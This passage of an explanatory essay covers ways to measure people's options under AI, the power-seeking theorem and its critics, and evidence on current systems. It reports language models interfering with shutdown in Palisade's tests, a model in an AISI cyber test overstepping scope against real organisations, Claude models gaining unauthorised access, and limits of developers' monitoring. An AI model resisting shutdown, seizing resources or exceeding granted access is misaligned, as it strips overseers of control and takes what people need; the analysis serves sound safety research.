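The zero point also depends on a technical assumption called coverage, which requires every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal. Heitzig and Potham adopt it, partly to keep individual power from going negative, but drop it when they compare their measure with empowerment. The table omits it too. If staying in the lodging counted as a goal that Rosa had already reached, it would add 1 to every sum. She would then have 3.17 bits with eight towns open, 1 bit with one town open, and 0 bits only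 with every town closed. An assessor can use either convention but must use the same one for the "before" and the "after".

Unlike empowerment, human power depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose the form is confusing, so Rosa is only nine times as likely to pick the town she wants as any particular other town. With eight towns, she picks the right one 9 times in 16, and her power is 1.34 bits. If the AI offers her sixteen towns, she picks the right one only 9 times in 24, and her power falls to 1.17 bits. At these odds, eight towns give her the most power. Her empowerment would still rise from 3 bits to 4 with sixteen towns, because the calculation leaves out her mistakes.

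The two measures agree more often than not in less contrived situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and compared empowerment with a quantity that rises and falls with human power. The rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two measures put a pair of situations in the same order about four times in five. But the simulations counted every outcome as a goal and included no useless switches or crossed wires. Real systems can have both, so the measures could agree less often there.

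### Goals that come true anyway

Choosing one of the eight towns rules out the others, but many goals can be achieved together. Suppose the AI puts Rosa in a house that is warm, dry, quiet, safe, well lit, close to a park, near a school and free of charge. If each of these counts as a separate goal, she is certain to reach all eight, and the formula gives her 3 bits even though she has decided nothing. The humanoids in Williamson's story could score well in the same way.

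The 2025 version suggests a list of goals in which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal, which rules this out. The revised version requires only that each course of events fulfil at least one. An assessor who wants 0 bits to mean no choice should use the stricter list.

Where goals have to overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a different calculation, which compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often a goal picked at random from the list comes true. In the comfortable house, both rates are 100 percent, so the result is 0 bits. With eight open towns, the first rate is still 100 percent but the second is 12.5 percent, so the result is 3 bits.

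This number is a lower limit on what an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens. It can also be above zero when people are thwarted more often than chance would explain, so an assessor has to check that the success rate is higher than the chance rate. The method is attractive because both rates are averages that could be calculated from the records of a working system, as long as somebody knows what each user was trying to do.

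### From one person to many

An AI can raise one person's score by lowering someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the grids, a loss that an assessment of the users alone would have missed.

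Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people in a single figure, P:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The sum has one term for each person, and the parameter ξ (xi) is greater than 0. With ξ = 1, a person who can surely reach eight goals contributes 1/8 to the sum, and a person who can surely reach only one contributes 1. A larger sum means a lower P, so the people with the fewest options affect P the most.

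As with individual power, some of the axioms require that names not affect P and that P rise whenever anyone's power does. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, which prevents a few extremely powerful people from raising the total. The form of P then follows from either of two principles about inequality. One is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as it does not reverse their order. The other is that some losses of power are too great to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person.

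Suppose Rosa and her neighbour Tom have 3 bits each. With ξ = 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P = 2. If Tom has 6 bits and Rosa has 0, the sum is 1/64 + 1, and P is about −0.02. The bits add up to 6 in both cases, and counting goals instead would make the unequal case look far better, with 65 goals against 16. P is much lower in the unequal case because Rosa has no choice left.

The parameter ξ decides how firmly P protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as

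k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Before the change, these k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which is at most 1 under this condition. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone contributes 1 and the others contribute a positive amount, so the sum has grown and P has fallen.

The protection is limited at ξ = 1, the value the 2025 paper chose for this purpose. At that value k can only be 1, so two other people could outweigh Rosa's loss if each went from 1 bit to more than 2. To protect one person's last bit from the gains of everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people alive. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. Anyone who uses P has to choose between letting many gains outweigh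 a person's last choice and letting the score for the whole world depend on a few people.

Among people who all have many options, by contrast, ξ = 1 allows fairly ordinary trade-offs. According to the 2025 paper, taking one option from someone who has many can be offset by giving two to another person with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many.

P also falls when the population grows. If n people each have individual power I, then P = ξI − log₂ n, so a thousand people with 3 bits each score about 10 bits lower than one person with 3 bits. The birth of a child with ordinary prospects would therefore count as a loss. Comparing values of P makes sense only between populations of the same size, or after adding log₂ n back to each value.

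P also leaves out what people can do together. Suppose Rosa's goal is to repeal the law that put an AI in charge of housing. The formula calculates her chance of success by averaging over everything her fellow citizens might want, so the chance that her vote and letters bring about repeal is close to zero, whether she lives in a healthy democracy or a dictatorship. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define the power of groups over shared goals, but their P does not include it. Empowerment has a similar gap. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that its formula for a single agent does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another. People change course largely by acting together, so a good value of P would not show that they still can.

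### What the measures miss

The result depends largely on the list of goals. If an assessor replaces "live in town 1" with nine goals, one for each street in the town, Rosa's list grows from 8 goals to 16 and her power from 3 bits to 4, although nothing has changed for her. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals that have many variants or are unusually broad can distort the result, and that someone could manipulate the list. As one remedy, they discuss treating every state in the model of the world as a goal. But then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world, which the model's builder decides. An assessor should at least settle the list before looking at the results and check whether a coarser or finer one would change the verdict.

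Trivial goals also count as much as vital ones. If one of the eight towns closes, Rosa's power falls from 3 bits to 2.81, whether that town had a dull high street or the only hospital that can treat her illness. This is the anonymity axiom of Pattanaik and Xu again. When every goal is certain, human power is the logarithm of the count that they themselves called naive. Giving each goal a weight would fix this, but it would violate the axiom that labels do not matter, and people would argue about who sets the weights.

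The measure also misses changes in what people want. C is the chance that a person would succeed if they pursued a goal, so it falls when the medical schools close in Costella's example, even if Bob has come to prefer farming. But if the schools stay open and an AI talks Bob out of medicine, his measured power does not change, because he would still succeed if he tried. Rosa's measured power would also stay the same if a persuasive assistant convinced her that seven of the towns are not for people like her. If she wrongly came to believe that those towns were closed, a good model of her behaviour could capture the loss, because she would no longer know how to get there. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models people who rely on an AI adviser, but leaves changes in what they want to future work.

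Oberman's own definition of power fills another gap. Heitzig and Potham calculate C from the AI's expected behavior, so Rosa has 3 bits as long as the housing system is expected to approve her applications, even if it could reject them tomorrow. Oberman measures what people can guarantee, meaning the best result they can secure when the AI sends the worst messages it can. He presents this as a numerical version of Pettit's freedom as non-domination. An assessor can use the same idea to put numbers on the two lists of options, those people have now and those they would keep if the AI acted against them. If the housing system can reject any application, Rosa has 3 bits on the first list and no attainable goals on the second.

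He also describes a comparison that needs neither weights nor a list of goals. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if it lets them bring about every future that the other does. Any measure that never falls when achievable futures are added will agree with this ranking. The comparison cannot rank many pairs of situations, such as being rich but housebound and being poor but able to travel. But if a change only removes futures, the assessor can call it a loss without calculating any bits.

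Nobody has measured a whole society with either formula. The experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has one simulated human in a small grid with a locked door. Song and colleagues estimated the empowerment of AI agents, not people, in text games, web browsing and tool use. In games simple enough to calculate the true value, their estimates had a rank correlation with it of 0.80 to 0.94. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies people on a large scale. It counts real chatbot conversations with signs that users have taken on distorted beliefs or acted against their own values, but does not try to calculate how many options those users have left. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 to 1 for human agency in society as a whole, but they call it conceptual shorthand, and it does not specify how influence is shared among people.

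Measuring a whole country's options in bits would take a list of its people's possible goals, a model of how its institutions respond, and a model of how millions of people would behave if they wanted something else. An assessor can already track the success rates of particular options, such as how often people who contest an automated decision get it changed. With ζ = 2, if that rate fell from 80 to 40 percent, this goal's contribution to a person's sum would drop to a quarter of its earlier value. An assessor can learn the rate only if somebody keeps contesting decisions, because an option that nobody uses leaves no record of whether it still works.

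## Checking whether an AI would take control of what people need

An AI could remove people's options directly by taking over the money, energy or computing power they depend on. Researchers have worked out the theory of this route in more detail than the theory of the others. The theory doesn't assume the AI is hostile to people, only that it has some other goal.

### Why almost any goal could lead to power

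In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals. Bostrom developed this idea, now usually called instrumental convergence, in 2012. A subgoal is convergent if it helps with a wide range of final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney lists the usual candidates, which include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and better cognitive abilities. He notes that many if not all of them are ways of getting power, broadly defined as the ability to achieve one's goals.

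Bales and colleagues use the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search through possible proofs. If somebody switched it off, it would prove no more theorems. So it has reason to want money and to avoid being switched off, although neither is part of its goal.

An AI could have these reasons and still not act on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates the claim that power would help an AI from the claim that the AI would pursue it. An argument that predicts catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to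 disempower humanity for good.

People can take the whole argument seriously without thinking the outcome is likely. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote one of its fullest versions, estimated in 2022 that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was above 10 percent, as Bales and colleagues report.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematics. In its model, the world is a set of states, and an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

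They define the agent's POWER in a state s as the reward it could attain from there, averaged over many reward functions it might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best attainable total reward from s − reward at s)

The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already at s and can't control that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. POWER resembles Heitzig and Potham's human power, but it takes a plain average over the possible goals and assumes that the agent never makes a mistake.

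Suppose an AI can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, where it stays for good. Right leads to a junction, from which it can move to any of three other end states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. In the left end state, the AI can get only that state's reward, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. At the junction, it can choose the best of three draws, so its POWER is the average of the best draw, 3/4.

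If the AI is patient (γ close to 1), practically only the end state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the best policy goes right three times in four. With a thousand end states on the right, it would go right 1,000 times in 1,001. If γ is 0, only the next state matters, and the two moves are equally likely to be the better one.

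The theorem doesn't require random rewards. An AI with fixed rewards of 4 for the left end state and 1, 2 and 3 for the three on the right goes left. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these rewards among the four end states, 6 make the AI go left and 18 make it go right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This guarantee is weaker than the three-to-one ratio in the example.

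Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can never leave. Most ways of shuffling rewards among states then favour staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player and end the game. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including ones quite unlike the game's real score. They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

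### When the AI's gain is people's loss

All of this concerns the AI's options, and the model includes no person who could lose any. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They conjecture, however, that patient optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Tarsney gives a case in which power isn't scarce. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each can bring about any possible order, so in this sense they all have absolute power at once. They can't all have this power if they want different things and refuse to give way, because one friend can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it.

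The off switch is the clearest case of this conflict, because an AI can't reliably stay on if people can reliably switch it off. The shutdown result therefore directly concerns people's option to switch an AI off, which is one of the options to change course that protect their other options.

With most other things, whether people lose out depends on supply. Suppose Rosa has eight goals she can surely reach, which gives her 3 bits of human power. Six of them need electricity, and an AI runs a data centre on the same grid. If the grid has spare capacity, the AI can double its consumption and Rosa still has all eight goals. If the grid is full and a new power station would take five years to build, the AI's quickest way to get more electricity is to have hers diverted. That would leave her with two goals, or 1 bit.

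The risk also depends on the AI's goal. An AI that needs a fixed amount of electricity to finish a job has little reason to take Rosa's share, while one that can always use more always has a reason to. Even a modest goal isn't completely safe, because the AI could use extra resources to make success slightly more certain or to check its work again.

The same questions give different answers for different things that an AI might acquire:

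| What the AI gains | When people lose options |
| --- | --- |
| Protection from shutdown | Immediately, because they can no longer stop it |
| Electricity, chips or land | When supply can't grow fast enough for both |
| Knowledge | Seldom, since sharing it doesn't use it up, unless it helps the AI get around people |
| Control of a computer network or a public office | When control is exclusive and people can't take it back |

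An assessor who sees an AI acquiring more of a resource should check who else needs it and how quickly anyone could produce more. An AI that rents idle computers overnight may gain as much POWER as one that outbids a hospital for electricity, but only the second leaves people with less of what they need.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled doesn't predict its behaviour. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shuffles of his values favour a crime. But his upbringing could not easily have given him the shuffled values, so his honesty isn't a matter of luck, and an AI's training isn't a random shuffle either.

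Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about the difficulty of training is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the AI can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the AI would tend to go there. So either the danger has an easy fix, or an intelligent AI would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, modelling shutdown as a single state gives no reason to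 expect the AI to avoid it. The measure of human power has the same weakness, since splitting one town into nine streets raised Rosa's score by one bit.

Dreamland damages the counting argument, but the theorem-proving AI's reason to stay on doesn't rely on counting. It can prove theorems only while it is running, however anyone divides up the states. The informal argument loses only the support that the theorem seemed to give it for goals in general.

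Another difficulty, which Turner has since acknowledged, is that trained AI systems don't follow optimal policies. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and he thinks his paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained system pursues. Reward is a signal that developers use to adjust a system during training. The trained system might have a goal that resembles the reward, a different goal, or a collection of habits and rules that hardly amounts to a goal.

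*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision-making process be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of those outcomes depend on staying active, more of the settings lead to staying active. This argument covers many imperfect decision-makers, including some that settle for a good enough result. But it still relies on counting settings, so Thorstad's question about which settings training would produce remains open.

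In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the informal thesis with decision theory by calculating which choices an AI with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. Such an AI leans towards choices that leave less to chance, that protect its present desires, and that give it more options later. He did not find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that keeping options open needn't mean removing people, because a world with fewer other agents also offers fewer ways to interact with them. Bales and colleagues reply that real AI systems won't have random desires, which weakens Gallow's negative results as much as it weakens the theorems.

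Even an AI's tendency to protect its current goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI would have one less reason to resist retraining by its developers.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He proves that an AI with an unknown goal is more likely to choose one branch of a decision over another if it could bring about a clearly wider range of outcomes there, but also that many pairs of branches can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In branch A, the AI can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In branch B, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An AI that accepts every outcome except one should choose A, which guarantees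 an acceptable outcome, while B gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An AI that values only a single outcome should choose B, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Without knowing the AI's goal, nobody can say which branch gives it more power.

This problem mostly disappears when the AI could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and an AI with poor alternatives might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be a poor guide to what an AI will do in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can come close to such power and trying to get it is dangerous.

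This route depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else an AI could get. Recursive self-improvement is one of the few processes that could let a single system gain near-absolute power, though Salib doubts that an AI would choose to start it. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Whether a misaligned AI would leave people alone

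An AI could have goals that nobody intended and still do people little harm. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned by the usual definitions but has no reason to take over a power station. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise seek some power, but not enough to destroy humanity.

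The comparison with states is only partly reassuring. States also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and strong states have often conquered weak ones. More importantly, a little concern for welfare protects people's lives better than it protects their options. An AI that cared slightly about people could take most of the world's energy and land and still keep everyone fed and healthy. Even if nobody died, that could be a catastrophe by the test of breadth, depth and reversibility.

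A misaligned AI might also cooperate because it needs people. Today people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines, and they could fight back if an AI attacked them. Trading with them would therefore take fewer resources and be less risky than fighting them. This is a good reason to expect cooperation from an AI that is not much more capable than people, but the reason gets weaker as machines take over the work and resistance becomes less likely to succeed. Mutual gains from trade don't protect the weaker party if the stronger one could take its resources and make better use of them.

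An AI that ignores people, as it might if its goals had nothing to do with them, could still harm them, just as a builder who drains a marsh harms the frogs without any ill will. Being ignored is safe only for people who have nothing the AI needs and pose no threat to it, and people who can shut it down are a threat.

Thorstad's other reason for optimism is that language models understand ordinary morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everybody tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it had the same goal. It replied that it would not, and that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. An AI that understands what people mean is less likely to follow an instruction to a harmful extreme, but a model's answer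 to a question about its conduct is weak evidence of how it will behave several hours into a difficult task with real tools.

### What current systems do

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research ran the best-known experiments on whether AI models interfere with being shut down. It gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next one. A model could finish the series only by interfering with the shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes did so even when explicitly instructed not to. The rate of interference reached 97 percent in some versions of the test.

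The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, so a fixed drive to survive is an unlikely explanation. The models may have been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. This is only partly comforting, because under instrumental convergence a system with no survival drive could still resist shutdown if it puts its task first and treats the shutdown as an obstacle.

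Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives more recent evidence, from a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs (21 percent), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

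With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, and it applies to one model in one unusual set-up. The count also does not show that the model was seeking lasting power. An assessor should record separately whether a model goes too far to finish a task, keeps access after the task is over, or resists when somebody tries to take that access away, because the last two would be much stronger evidence of an AI that holds on to what people need. Still, the test weakens the argument from moral understanding, because a model that can explain why it should respect other people's systems may fail to respect them in the middle of a job.

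Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The cases are therefore poor evidence that the models would knowingly break into real systems. They are better evidence of the models' abilities and of how easily a mistaken belief about the situation can make a permitted action harmful.

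Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and no further case of similar or worse severity was found. Four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate of misbehaviour, because the wider search deliberately included many records of other kinds of work. Finding no more cases is encouraging but not conclusive, because the first search missed one and an AI from the same family did the final review.

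AI companies receive some independent scrutiny. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had made that case. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from any problems that remain. Anthropic also lists several ways it could be wrong. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than it believes,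 or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

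The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's criticism deserves some weight because it came from an outside group that criticised Anthropic this openly while depending on it for evidence.

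METR's reason for agreeing matters more here than its agreement. An estimate that the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough holds only for models of about that capability, and recursive self-improvement would raise capability first. An assessor who reads that a developer rates this risk as low should therefore check how much of the case would still hold if the next model were far more capable. In METR's view, not much of Anthropic's case would still hold for such a model.

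## Checking whether helpful AI narrows what people choose

An honest AI that tries only to do what its user wants could still leave that user with fewer and fewer options. Mitelut and colleagues argue that intent alignment leads to this by default, because advice changes what people value and the AI then serves the changed values. Safeguards against an AI that takes over power stations or resists shutdown would not catch this, because the AI takes nothing from anyone.

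### How advice could change what people want

Upbringing, friends, politics and now AI systems all shape what people want. Mitelut and colleagues object that the usual picture of intent alignment, in which a person forms a goal, the AI pursues it, and the person judges the result, ignores where the goal comes from. If an AI's success depends on human approval, it can do better either by doing more for people or because people become easier to satisfy.

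A music service might have a listener who likes jazz, folk, opera and techno. Someone who likes only techno is easier to please. If the suggestions lean slightly towards techno, the listener may come to like it more, so they respond better to the next techno suggestion and the service suggests more of it. Their taste can narrow this way without anyone lying to them or trying to narrow it.

Mitelut and colleagues also doubt that human nature limits how far people's choices can be narrowed. A well-known psychological theory holds that people have innate needs for autonomy, belonging and competence. But enslaved people could meet all three needs to some extent, by choosing among the few things allowed to them, feeling close to other captives and becoming good at the forced work. Hunger is very hard to talk anyone out of, but a taste for a particular dish or a commitment to a social cause is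 much easier to change. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI might therefore put pressure on the most changeable goals first, though they offer no evidence that any system does this.

### The simulations

Their simulations start with a person who chooses repeatedly among four actions. The rewards differ, but all four pay the same on average. The person has no favourite and picks at random, while an AI watches and works out which action seems best. Mitelut and colleagues ran this ten times for 10,000 steps each, with these average results:

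| Reward | Chance of getting it | Average reward | How often the AI ranks the action best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

The AI develops favourites because of how it learns, even though it has the exact value of each reward to the person. Each time the person tries an action, the AI moves its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way towards the reward received. The estimate for the safe action settles at 1. For the action with the rarest reward, one success can lift the estimate from 0 to 10, but each failure then cuts it by a tenth, so it falls below 1 after 22 failures in a row. The next success takes 100 tries on average, so the AI rates this action below the safe one most of the time, although the two are equally good.

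Mitelut and colleagues say the bias arises because estimates of riskier actions vary more and so are highest more often. That fits the first three actions but not the fourth, whose estimates vary the most but are highest least often. The AI's short memory explains all four figures better, as does the rule that it must always name a single winner. An AI that averaged every result it had seen would end up with four estimates fairly close to 1, and if it also reported near-ties as ties, it would have no real favourite.

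So far the AI has only watched the person, without influencing them. The second simulation leaves the AI out and lets outside events raise or lower the value of each action at random. Over 10,000 steps, the person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often, with small exceptions, because the random influences mostly cancel out.

The third simulation reintroduces the AI as an adviser that recommends the action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation makes the person value that action slightly more. This effect is only 1/200 the size of the random outside influence, but one action gradually crowds out the other three until practically all of the person's reward comes from it. The total reward also rises, because the person now values that action more, so anyone judging the AI by its user's satisfaction would consider it a success.

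A nudge that weak can eventually outweigh outside events because it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that outside events randomly move an action's value up or down by one unit at every step. After 10,000 steps, most of these moves have cancelled out, and the typical net change is about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit per step that always favours the same action has added 50 units by then. After a million steps, it has added 5,000 units, while the typical random change is about 1,000.

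Mitelut and colleagues then try two remedies. The first, which other researchers had proposed for recommendation systems that polarise their users, is to freeze the AI's knowledge so that it keeps using the person's original values and never learns the new ones. This slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, probably because a frozen AI no longer responds to the changes it has caused but still pushes in a constant direction. The second is a hard limit on how far the AI can shift the value of any action. This preserves choice much better, which they call a "trivial result". The limit is a crude stand-in for their broader proposal to penalise an AI for lost human agency.

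### How much the result assumes

The narrowing comes from a single assumption, that recommending something makes the person value it more. Without this assumption, the first two simulations show no runaway loss. The third shows that even a very weak influence is enough to cause narrowing if it is steady, but it doesn't show that real advice has such an influence.

The model also leaves out anything that would counteract the AI's nudges. The simulated person never gets bored with a favourite, and no friend suggests something different. A real listener may be tired of techno after a month, and a restaurant that an AI recommends to everyone fills up. A modest amount of boredom could outweigh a nudge of 1/200. The model isn't specific to AI, since a parent or a newspaper that gave the same advice 10,000 times would have the same effect in it. In practice, AI changes how often people ask for advice,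 how much they trust the answer and how many kinds of decision they ask about.

Mitelut and colleagues also make the bolder claim that intent-aligned systems will converge on changing people as a strategy. The simulations don't test this, because the programmers fixed the nudge in advance instead of letting the AI discover that nudging works.

It is also debatable whether the simulated person has lost any options. The other three actions are still available, but the person has stopped wanting to take them. An option disappears only when disuse removes it, for example when the folk club shuts for lack of an audience or when someone forgets a skill. Narrower choices are an early sign of this loss, but an assessor has to check separately whether it follows.

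### Would an AI learn that people want options?

One objection to the whole argument is that people like having choices, so an AI that had learned human values would value choice too and would keep alternatives open without any special rule. On this view, the adviser in the simulation is just badly aligned.

Mitelut and colleagues expected this reply. They answer that an AI would infer the wish for options only from indirect signs, that it would trade the wish off against everything else people want, and that the wish itself can be influenced. They therefore want agency to be a separate goal that comes first. In a footnote, though, they accept that ordinary intent alignment could be enough if developers gave the AI the task of preserving people's long-term agency. The remaining dispute is whether developers have to specify that task explicitly.

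The simulation can't settle this, because the person in the model values only four actions and has no wish for choice that the AI could learn. The reply is right about that, but it also assumes that people's wish for choice shows up in the data AI systems learn from, and the best evidence on that is discouraging.

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers picked out those in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. Users gave these interactions a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average only where the conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own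 values, often with regret.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to take over, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Training on human approval had therefore not made the model favour answers that protect people's own judgement, or answers that undermine it. The reply looks weak for an AI that learns from immediate approval, though it might still hold for one that learned from what people think of its advice a year later.

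### Whether gentle influence adds up

Researchers could test the simulated nudge on real people. They could give one group a chatbot that leans slightly towards one view on a topic, give another group a neutral chatbot, and compare the groups' opinions over several months.

Suppose the leaning chatbot had moved opinion by 1 percentage point after eight weeks. At a steady rate, that would be 6 or 7 points in a year. But the effect might level off or fade, which would be a good reason to doubt that slight influences add up as they do in the model. The choice of topic would matter too, because a user may ask for help with messages, meals and purchases far more often than they bring up politics.

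Deliberate persuasion is probably more dangerous than the side effects of ordinary advice, because an AI told to change people's minds can look for the argument that works best on each person. Such an AI can be perfectly intent-aligned with the campaign or company that runs it while targeting the person it talks to.

Persuasion can also give people options back. For example, someone who stops believing that every doctor is part of a plot can consider going to a hospital again. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, though many had thought such beliefs nearly impossible to change.

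### Do AI systems all suggest the same things?

If an adviser's suggestions narrow what people consider, asking a different adviser helps less when all the advisers give similar suggestions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 language models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times each. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers to score how close two answers are in meaning. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

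In 79 percent of cases, the answers that one model gave to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote an identical motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey", for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

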